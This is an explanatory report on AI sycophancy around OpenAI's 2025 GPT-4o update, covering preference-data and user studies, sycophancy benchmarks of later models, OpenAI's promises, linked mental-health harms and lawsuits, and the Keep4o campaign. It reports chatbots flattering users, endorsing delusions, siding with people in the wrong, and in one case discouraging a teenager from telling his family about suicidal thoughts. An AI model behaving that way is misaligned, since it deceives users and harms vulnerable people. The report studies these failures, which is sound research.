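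### When agreement is the right answer

It is fine for a model to match a user's beliefs if those beliefs are true. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, separates warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement. Inappropriate agreement means endorsing what users claim, want or believe about themselves when the model should have corrected it, qualified it or pushed back. Congratulating someone on giving up their medication is sycophantic, while congratulating them on correct algebra is not, even though the two responses may be equally agreeable.

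The researchers used a language model to grade the answers. It labeled each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on, then rated the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its classification of answers as sycophantic or not matched that of a majority of human judges on 92 percent of 299 test items.

They applied the grader to three datasets. They say the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. In Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, visitors vote on answers to their own prompts; an early GPT-4o had done unexpectedly well there. Community Alignment, designed to study differences in values, records choices among four answers by annotators in five countries.

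Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The last column counts only inappropriate agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Gap, inappropriate agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
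| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

The most common result in all three datasets was a tie. When only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, raters chose it about 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment.

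Raters in Chatbot Arena also disliked wrongful contradiction. The answers they preferred were 4.1 points less likely than the rejected ones to challenge a valid claim, twice the gap for inappropriate agreement. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of chatbots that correct people who are right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF well. The gap there was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. The conclusion fits Chatbot Arena less well. Among the slices of that data they highlight, the gap was largest for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's insistence that they did nothing wrong in a quarrel when they plainly did. It was 23.4 points for those claims,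 compared with 14.2 for valid factual ones.

In Community Alignment, raters slightly favored the less agreeable answer to such claims (−2.3). The researchers report results for subsets with as few as 101 comparisons. At that size, the margin of error would be about 13 or 14 points either way, so the Chatbot Arena figure would still be clearly positive, but the Community Alignment figure could easily be due to chance.

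Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most similar to ChatGPT's ratings, because its voters judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues had predicted more sycophancy under that arrangement. The result is consistent with their prediction but does not confirm it, because the datasets also differ in subjects, users and the models that wrote the answers.

A weak preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters favored inappropriate agreement 55 percent of the time on every prompt, and the answers differed in no other way. With β at 10, the idealized training rule from the previous section would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by a little over seven. If agreeing answers began as half of all replies, they would end up as nearly nine in ten. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so their study doesn't show how much of the preference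 a real model would learn.

The researchers did the work at Meta, which has trained its own chatbots on users' reactions and would benefit from a finding that human ratings contribute only weakly to sycophancy. Three of them also helped to build Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest gap. But HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena come from outside Meta, and the researchers published their code. They also repeated the grading with two other models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and preferred answers were still more agreeable on average in every dataset. The three models' grades for individual answers matched only moderately, so small differences between the datasets' gaps mean little.

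### Flattery that no rater asked for

Developers also train models on scores given by other language models, which work from written criteria called rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics alone could teach a model to agree with users. From a catalog of values observed in real conversations with AI, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one that prioritized it and one that prioritized its opposite. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

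The researchers trained a separate version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained to prioritize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of test replies on average, compared with 36.93 percent for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference had grown from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 points, and it went in the same direction for all 20 values.

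This effect is small, and the researchers chose the values to produce it. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to flatter from a careless definition of supportiveness, without any user voting for it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's unidentified primary reward signal depended on definitions like these.

Information about the user had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into accepting a doubtful claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). In GPT-4o, it rose from about 28 percent to about 46 percent.

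Adding a profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text was not the cause. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. The users were synthetic, and none of their messages contained a valid claim, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. The comparison is still relevant to the April update because memory was one of the changes OpenAI named. In this experiment, the model agreed more with the same message when it had a description of the sender, although letting ChatGPT remember your job and religion is not the same as asking it to agree with you.

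### How people judge a chatbot that flatters them

Preference datasets record which answer someone chose, but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

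In one experiment, 804 people each read one of four such posts and imagined having written it. Some then read a GPT-4o reply that sided with the poster, and others read a rewritten reply that sided with the forum's readers. The replies came from GPT-4o's November 2024 version, so the model could side with posters like this well before the April update.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table compares people who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones.

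| What participants reported | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

On the seven-point scale for being in the right, the differences were 2.04 and 1.04 points. Scores for repair, which meant apologizing, doing something to make things better, or changing one's own behavior, fell by 1.45 and 0.49 points. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied the tone, but a friendlier tone did not change people's judgments. The effect came from the verdict, which suggests that OpenAI could have removed the gushing manner in April without removing the harm.

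Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the research in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in all. They again found that a single interaction made people less willing to repair a conflict. In both versions, the researchers measured people's intentions, not whether they apologized.

The critical chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to condemn participants whatever they had done, although some had presumably behaved well. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of flattery and condemnation, and can't show that people would prefer flattery to a fair assessment. The critical chatbot's replies must still have averaged around 5 out of 7 for quality, since a difference of 0.46 points amounted to 9 percent in that experiment.

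In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) made a milder comparison. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to find the faults in two programs, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Every student used two GPT-4.1 chatbots, one instructed to validate their beliefs and one without those instructions, which usually corrected their mistakes politely. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's misunderstandings for both chatbots, information that ChatGPT would not normally have.

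The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is the program as the students received it and 100 is the fully repaired version. Students improved the program by an average of 49.29 points with the corrective chatbot and 4.78 points with the sycophantic one (p = .003). Individual results varied widely. The students brought similar shares of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and relied on both about equally, but they spent much more time on bad advice when the chatbot confirmed their mistakes.

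The 24 students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly, though with so few students, Bo and colleagues could have missed a modest preference in either direction. The students did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas and for how much they believed the program had improved. Seventeen did not notice the sycophancy, and some attributed the differences between the chatbots to their own prompts. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions.

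People rated a flattering chatbot above one that condemned them, but not significantly above one that corrected them politely. In Sharma and colleagues' test, flattery beat a bare correction 95 percent of the time but usually lost to a correction with an explanation. The settings are very different, and the 95 percent figure came from a preference model rather than from people, but together the results suggest that people mind harsh or curt answers more than correction. A developer who compares flattering answers only with blunt ones will overestimate how much people want flattery.

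### Clicks, choices and considered views

Someone who clicks thumbs-up is reacting to one answer and may never see a more candid alternative. Users who choose between two answers do see an alternative, but the developer decides which two to show. If both praise a bad business plan, users can't object to the praise by choosing either one. A considered view of a policy is about how the model should treat everyone, including people who are wrong and don't know it. People need some idea of the policy's likely effects to form such a view.

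If ten people each showed ChatGPT a business plan, and it called every plan excellent although nine were bad, all ten might click thumbs-up, because each would take the praise as information about their own plan. If asked whether ChatGPT should call every plan excellent, all ten might say no, because they would then learn nothing from the praise. These responses are consistent. The ten people liked the praise because they believed it was selective, and that belief is false if ChatGPT praises every plan.

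Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that people mistake flattery for honesty. Participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" and said it gave an "honest assessment". They mentioned objectivity about as often as the people who used the critical chatbot. They seem to have approved of the flattering chatbot partly because they thought it was honest.

A developer could object that people may say they want candor and then go back to whichever chatbot is kinder. Bo and colleagues point out that stated preferences often differ from the ones people reveal by choosing. One student in their study said "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude", yet the students as a group enjoyed both chatbots about equally. This is a good reason to distrust surveys about candor. But a choice reveals what someone wants only if they know what they are choosing, and most of these students did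 not notice the relevant difference between the two chatbots.

A rater's instructions can also change which answers it prefers. Sharma and colleagues showed this with the Claude 2 preference model, which had learned from its training data to reward both truth and agreement with the user. When they put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, the model selected less sycophantic answers without any retraining.

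Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with people. They suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may think more consciously about values. The overall gap in Community Alignment was just as small in English conversations alone, so language doesn't explain the difference. But the datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the instructions.

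Researchers could measure how far users' clicks depart from the policy they would endorse by showing the same pairs of answers to three randomly chosen groups. One group would pick the answer they liked, another the answer that would serve them best in a month, and the third the answer a chatbot should give to anyone in that position. If the first group chose flattery much more often than the third, that would show a large gap between clicks and endorsed policy. None of these studies included such a test.

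### How far ratings can count as consent

People can consent to a norm only if they know what it is and that their action will help establish it. The users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the April version, but they were judging replies and had no way of knowing that their approval would help choose the default for everyone else. They also could not consent for other people. For example, when ChatGPT tells a user that they owe no apology, the person who deserved one has not rated that reply.

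Users' ratings are better evidence about a reply's tone than about its accuracy. Readers can see exclamation marks, compliments and friendliness, so someone who clicks thumbs-up for them knows what they are approving. But users can't tell from a reply alone that it left out the main problem with their plan, or that everyone else's plan got the same praise. OpenAI could reasonably cite ratings when deciding how warm GPT-4o should sound, but ratings would be a poor defense for telling people that bad plans were good.

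Some people want validation and know they are getting it, including the Reddit users who said it had helped them through trauma or isolation. Under the Model Spec, they could already get it by asking. Their wishes are a reason to keep that option, but not to give validation to people who asked for an opinion and believed they had received one.

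## Tests and records after the rollback: what changed

Within five days of the April release, OpenAI had responded to complaints by giving users a different version of GPT-4o. Whether this fixed the problem depends on how flattering that version was, how later models did in tests, and what OpenAI did about the promises in its two posts.

### The version users got back

On May 2, OpenAI wrote that users now had an earlier version "with more balanced responses". This was GG, the late March version. But Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Khaleej Times, GG was one of the versions he meant. OpenAI could have gone back further but, according to the New York Times, did not want to lose the March update's gains in math, science and coding.

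Critics had asked for an end to the flattery, but the rollback only returned it to its early April level. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, published in February 2026, also describes the restored version, GG, as still sycophantic. Neither article gives a rate for GG, so readers can't tell how much sycophancy the rollback removed. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whom Georgetown Law quotes, thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

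The first public checks were small. After the rollback, Anna Stewart of CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that no evidence supports the claim that any human is literally a deity, but offered to explore the idea as a metaphor. The answer was sensible, but a single blunt question with nothing leading up to it can't detect behavior that develops over a long conversation. Georgetown Law quotes a user who had talked to GPT-4o for an hour before it "began insisting that I am a divine messenger from God".

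Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had cited the Model Spec in April, had led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), posted on May 8, he wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests before the April release and asked what they would have shown. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy questions that OpenAI could have used. A good score on them might have falsely reassured the company, because such tests had often missed the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

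Adler later analyzed a long conversation in which ChatGPT told a man named Brooks that he was a genius who could save the world. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages from the conversation, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed that Brooks was unique. Adler chose this conversation because it had gone badly, so the percentages can't be typical of ChatGPT. They do show that the problem was steady agreement across many messages, most of which would have looked unremarkable in a screenshot.

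### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a third-party listing of benchmark results, gives preliminary figures for a version called gpt-5-main. The prevalence of sycophancy changed by −0.69 among free users and −0.75 among paying users, which most likely means it fell by 69 and 75 percent. The figures must come from OpenAI, because nobody else can run an A/B test on ChatGPT. If so, the company had begun to measure sycophancy in the kind of trial it had used in April mainly to learn whether people liked the answers.

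The listing doesn't give the starting rate. A 69 percent fall would leave about 16 flattering replies per 100 if there had been 50, but about three if there had been 10. The result also depends on what OpenAI counted as sycophancy. A grader that looked for gushing compliments would miss a calm reply assuring someone that they owed no apology.

OpenAI also began to look for distress among its users. After GPT-5's release, its safety team analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the Times reports. The team also estimated that 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million people on the same base, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the two groups may overlap. These estimates show how many people could be at risk from flattery but not how many of them GPT-5 flattered, since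 someone in a manic episode may have received a careful answer.

A year later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update to a newer model. OpenAI said the update would make the model more reliable with facts and that the model now offers a useful correction when mere agreement would not help. That behavior is close to what the Model Spec had required since February 2025, but OpenAI was describing the update, not reporting a measurement.

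### Independent tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in long conversations with a troubled user. They tested each model through ChatGPT and through the API, the connection software developers use. For each of the four combinations, they ran 14 conversations of 20 turns. The opening messages concerned episodes of psychosis or mania, homemade scientific theories, and conspiracy theories about vaccines, UFOs and the weather.

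Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants pasted in each message by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four helpful behaviors (pushing back, calming things down, changing to a safer subject, and referring the user to outside help) and four harmful ones (sycophancy, raising the emotional stakes, reinforcing a delusion, and giving harmful advice). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The main score is the sum of these ratings divided by the number of turns, so three instances rated 3 in 20 turns would score 9/20, or 0.45.

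In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behavior. The difference in helpful behavior was small. In one of its worst conversations, about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake company denial.

GPT-5 still scored nearly 1 for sycophancy, and it flattered the user more than it pushed back. Kirgis and colleagues describe this score as nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. But the score also reflects how strong each instance is, so one strong instance every three turns would give the same result. GPT-5 may therefore have flattered less often than their description suggests.

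Averaged over the whole conversation, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often in ChatGPT, but they did so at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A person who had become more convinced of a delusion by the eighteenth turn would have been more likely to hear about help from GPT-5.

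With only 14 conversations in each group, some of the results are imprecise. GPT-5's score for raising the stakes averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations, which gives a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. The two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors). The researchers used temporary chats, so they could not measure the effect of memory, one of the changes OpenAI had named in April. They also tested the version of GPT-4o in service months after the rollback, so their results support the claim that GPT-5 improved on late GPT-4o but don't show whether GG improved on HH.

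Other outside testers reached similar conclusions about GPT-5. In October 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. An MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, though weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

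### Testing the model that people use

Researchers usually test models through the API because they can automate the tests. Kirgis and colleagues found that this can make a model look either worse or better than it is in ChatGPT. GPT-4o's harmful score was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT, where it also referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API. OpenAI had offered both API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

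*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models (2026)* examines the same problem using everyday quarrels instead of delusions. One of its tests pairs a Reddit post whose author other readers had judged to be in the right with a version told by the person at fault. A model that sides with whoever is writing will give the two people incompatible verdicts. This makes the test a useful check on flattery, since the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's tone.

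Test results can also go out of date quickly. The first results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues adapted, date from mid-August 2025. On the same 14 opening messages, GPT-5 then showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior through the API. When the researchers repeated the test in early October, GPT-5's ratio had reversed, although the model had the same name, while GPT-4o's behavior had barely changed.

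The researchers take this as a warning that companies can alter a model without telling the people who test it. According to the Times, OpenAI announced an update in October that it said helped GPT-5 recognize distress, so the change may not have been silent. Either way, a researcher who published the August result in October would have described a model no longer in service. An unwelcome change could make test results outdated in the same way, and users might again be the first to notice it.

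### Newer models

*Lost in Delusion (2026)* compares matching conversations in which a user grows more distressed, with and without delusions. GPT-5.5 remained sympathetic without endorsing the delusion. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was also safe, but more clinical and dismissive.

Some smaller open models largely stopped intervening once the distress was part of a delusion, even though they could recognize it. When the researchers had models rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88 percent of the last four turns of the delusional conversations. A test that checked only whether models recognized distress would therefore have passed models that did too little about it.

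*FIGS (2026)* attempts to measure flattery without penalizing kindness. It uses 390 test cases for sycophancy and 110 for "calibrated validation", meaning support that suits the situation. The table gives the percentage of cases each model failed, first with the study's baseline prompt and then with its "factual" prompt.

| Model | Sycophancy, baseline | Sycophancy, factual | Calibrated validation, baseline | Calibrated validation, factual |
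|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

With the baseline prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference is too large to be chance. Its failures were also milder. Sol got the worst possible score in 50 of the 390 cases, and Astra in 12. Every model did worst on the rule about resisting pressure, which Sol broke in 178 cases.

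The *FIGS* result shows that a model released more than a year after the rollback could still give way to users in a demanding test. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's August statement that Sol would correct users when agreeing with them wouldn't help, because the August update was for ChatGPT and the same model can behave differently elsewhere.

The factual prompt cut sycophancy to below 10 percent in all three models, which supports OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to change the system prompt first. But it also made the models withhold support that people should have received, in about a quarter of cases for Sol. Another prompt was better at limiting sycophancy while preserving appropriate support. With it, Astra failed 8.2 percent of the sycophancy cases and none of the validation cases. So a developer can keep at least that model warm without accepting much flattery.

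TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five informal tests a journalist ran on a new account. ChatGPT refused to accept that people use only 10 percent of their brains, even when she claimed to have researched neuroscience. It also advised her not to quit a secure job to build an app with no plan, money or technical skills. When she said social media had made people happier, it agreed "with part of that", but when she said the opposite, it answered "Broadly, yes".

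The journalist then asked ChatGPT to guess her intelligence from a short conversation. It called her "clearly above average" and argued for this before mentioning that it couldn't infer an IQ. In April 2025, the model had estimated Josh Whiton's IQ at 130 to 145 in response to a misspelled question. The newer answer is more cautious. The journalist may well be above average, but ChatGPT had little evidence for saying so. Five questions from one person can't establish how often ChatGPT flatters users, but her results match a pattern in the larger studies, in which models resist factual errors more easily than chances to praise the user.

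### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI made some of its promises firmly and hedged others, which affects what would count as keeping them.

| Promise | What OpenAI committed to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy evaluations before release | Making them part of the deployment process | Partly documented. The Times reports that OpenAI saw an urgent need to speed up this work, and Wizwand lists a sycophancy measure from an early GPT-5 A/B test. |
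| Behavior as a ground for blocking launches | Blocking a launch on qualitative signals even if A/B results look good | Hard to verify, since outsiders see the models OpenAI launches and rarely hear of those it holds back. |
| Opt-in "alpha" test phase | A plan to introduce one "in some cases" | Unconfirmed. OpenAI could skip the phase for any given update without breaking this promise. |
| Fuller release notes | Announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations | Kept in at least one case. In August 2026 OpenAI published a system card, a report on safety testing, for an incremental update that also had its own announcement. |
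| Selectable personalities | Letting users choose from several defaults | Kept. By November 2025 users could choose options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", according to the Times. |
| "Democratic feedback" on defaults | "Exploring new ways" to include it | OpenAI held a public-input exercise on the Model Spec in 2025. The section on sycophancy did not change that year. |

Selectable personalities were the promise that OpenAI most clearly kept and the easiest for outsiders to check. The Decoder reports that the company later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These help people who find ChatGPT's manner tiresome, but they do less for people who don't realize that its praise is unreliable and so have no reason to change the setting.

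Letting concerns about a model's behavior block its launch would have made the most difference in April, when OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts because users had liked the model. The company faced similar pressure again in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Four employees described the message to the Times, and a memo linked to it set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

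This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, since a company can try to win users and still hold back a model that flatters them. But the hands-on testers' doubts about HH became public only because the launch went wrong. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the promise if OpenAI published such objections for every launch, along with its reasons for going ahead.

OpenAI said "democratic feedback" would help it learn how people wanted ChatGPT to evolve "not just interaction by interaction, but over time". Public input on the Model Spec lets people comment on the rules, but the rule on flattery was not the problem in April. Improving the Spec may not change how much weight OpenAI gives to a thumbs-up.

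OpenAI could consult a representative group of users on how far some people's approval should shape the default for everyone. It could show them examples of what the model produces when that approval gets more or less weight, then report which of their answers it followed. Participants could form an informed opinion about the formula's effects without seeing the formula itself.

### Harms that the complaint missed

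Most of the people who complained in April recognized the flattery, but in the months that followed, reporters found users who had believed it. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet and that he should warn national security agencies. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

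That count is evidence of a serious pattern, but it doesn't give a rate, because the reporters went looking for cases and nobody knows how many they missed. It also doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis. Some people may already have been ill, and the chatbot could have made their condition worse, had little effect, or been something they turned to as the illness developed.

The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would account for many of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

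OpenAI had not been in a good position to find these cases itself because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The Times reports that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. But its researchers, working with the MIT lab, had analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. They found that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most.

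In this research, the most frequent ChatGPT users included those who were doing worst. The heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. Under either explanation, OpenAI should have been cautious about treating people returning often as a sign that a model was good for them. HH had done well on that measure.

The timing of the harms also shows that rolling back one update could do little about them. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. HH was in service only for the last days of April, so most of those conversations must have been with earlier versions. The Times reports that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August.

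### What a court can compel

By the end of November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. In early February 2026, a California judge ordered 13 suits over ChatGPT consolidated, The Decoder reports. They involve users who died by suicide, attempted it or had breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person. Lawyers for the victims allege that GPT-4o put engagement and long conversations ahead of safety. Consolidation lets one judge handle related cases together and does not establish that the allegations are true or that ChatGPT caused any of the harm.

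The plaintiffs have a harder case to make than the people who posted screenshots. In April, a screenshot showing a dangerous reply from the model was enough for a dispute. A family suing over a death generally has to prove that the company was legally at fault and that its fault contributed to the death. OpenAI's admission that it launched HH despite its testers' doubts may be relevant to how careful the company was, but it has little bearing on the case of someone who had been using another version.

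The plaintiffs gain access to evidence. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that refuses. The users who complained in April could only ask for information, and OpenAI chose what to tell them. In a case about GPT-4o's training or release, lawyers could seek the messages in the Slack channel on sycophancy, which would show when employees opened the channel and whether the people who approved HH had read the messages. They could also ask who those people were, and seek the reward weights for each version and any sycophancy results OpenAI obtained later.

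Georgetown Law also asked how, after the rollback, OpenAI told people who had received these replies that it now considered such behavior a safety concern. The April complaint left that question unanswered. A post on OpenAI's website might never reach someone who had taken the model's advice and didn't follow technology news. A court can award damages to people who prove their claims, and in some cases can order a company to change its conduct or notify those affected.

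A lawsuit can influence a company before any ruling. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, the Times reports. According to Kirgis and colleagues, plaintiffs also cite OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5 in legal filings as evidence that the company tested inadequately for the behavior that could lead to such tragedies. OpenAI can dispute that reading of the document.

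Lawsuits are poorly suited to most complaints about flattery. Someone who disliked being called a genius, or who opened a bad café after the chatbot encouraged the idea, would struggle to show an injury that justifies a lawsuit. Even in serious cases, a judge may keep internal documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before the public sees them. Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI rolled back the update within five days of its release, while the order to consolidate the lawsuits came nine months later, before any trial had been held.

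## The opposite campaign: users who wanted GPT-4o kept

While families were suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, other users were campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o for the company to keep it. The campaign became known as Keep4o. Critics in April 2025 had wanted OpenAI to withdraw a version that flattered people, but from August these users wanted it to keep a model that outside testers still found more sycophantic than its successor.

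### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace every other model so that users no longer had to pick one for each task. Willison agreed that the old model menu was bad, and pointed out that many people had stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default. Heavy use of GPT-4o before August was therefore weak evidence that people preferred it.

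Altman reversed the decision the next day. According to TechRadar's *We hear you*, a user in a Reddit question session complained that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and Altman replied that he was working on something. He then announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while OpenAI watched usage and considered how long to offer it, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). Within days OpenAI had put the model back in the menu for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported. Free users did not get it back.

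In September OpenAI began letting ChatGPT switch models partway through a conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone who turned to GPT-4o in distress could therefore get answers from a different model.

Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestreamed session with Altman in October. The Decoder reports that he said some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Later that year, it gave users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3.

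According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Some other users tried to rebuild the model at home through the API, Fortune (2026) reported. But on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, Wu notes, before the updates of March and April 2025. Campaigners could therefore still use a version of GPT-4o, but probably not the one they had used in ChatGPT.

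### Who campaigned, and for what

Two studies examine the campaign's posts on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first protest, from August 6 to 14, 2025. Lai, of Syracuse University, collected 1,482 English posts, and two people checked each one for ten themes. About 27 percent showed relational attachment, meaning that the writer treated GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent showed instrumental dependency, such as reliance on the model for work.

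Both percentages are rougher than they look. The 27 percent represents 402 posts, but Lai's table of themes lists 489 in which the writer saw GPT-4o as more than a tool, and the codebook places that theme under relationships. The 402 figure must leave that theme out or count it differently. Only 55 posts had the code for productivity, so most of the 192 posts in the instrumental group probably qualified through "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued, validated and understood. Both percentages also count posts rather than people, and the ten most active of the 381 accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts.

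Lai also used word lists to examine how people described losing the model. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", 16 did so. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Some of the link with rights may come from overlap between the word lists, since Lai's examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of lost choice and "consent" as a sign of a rights claim. But the pattern fits many campaigners' complaint that OpenAI had decided for them.

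Wu, an independent researcher, followed the campaign from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts according to Wu's definitions. About 40 percent of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count toward two reasons.

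| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 36.7% |
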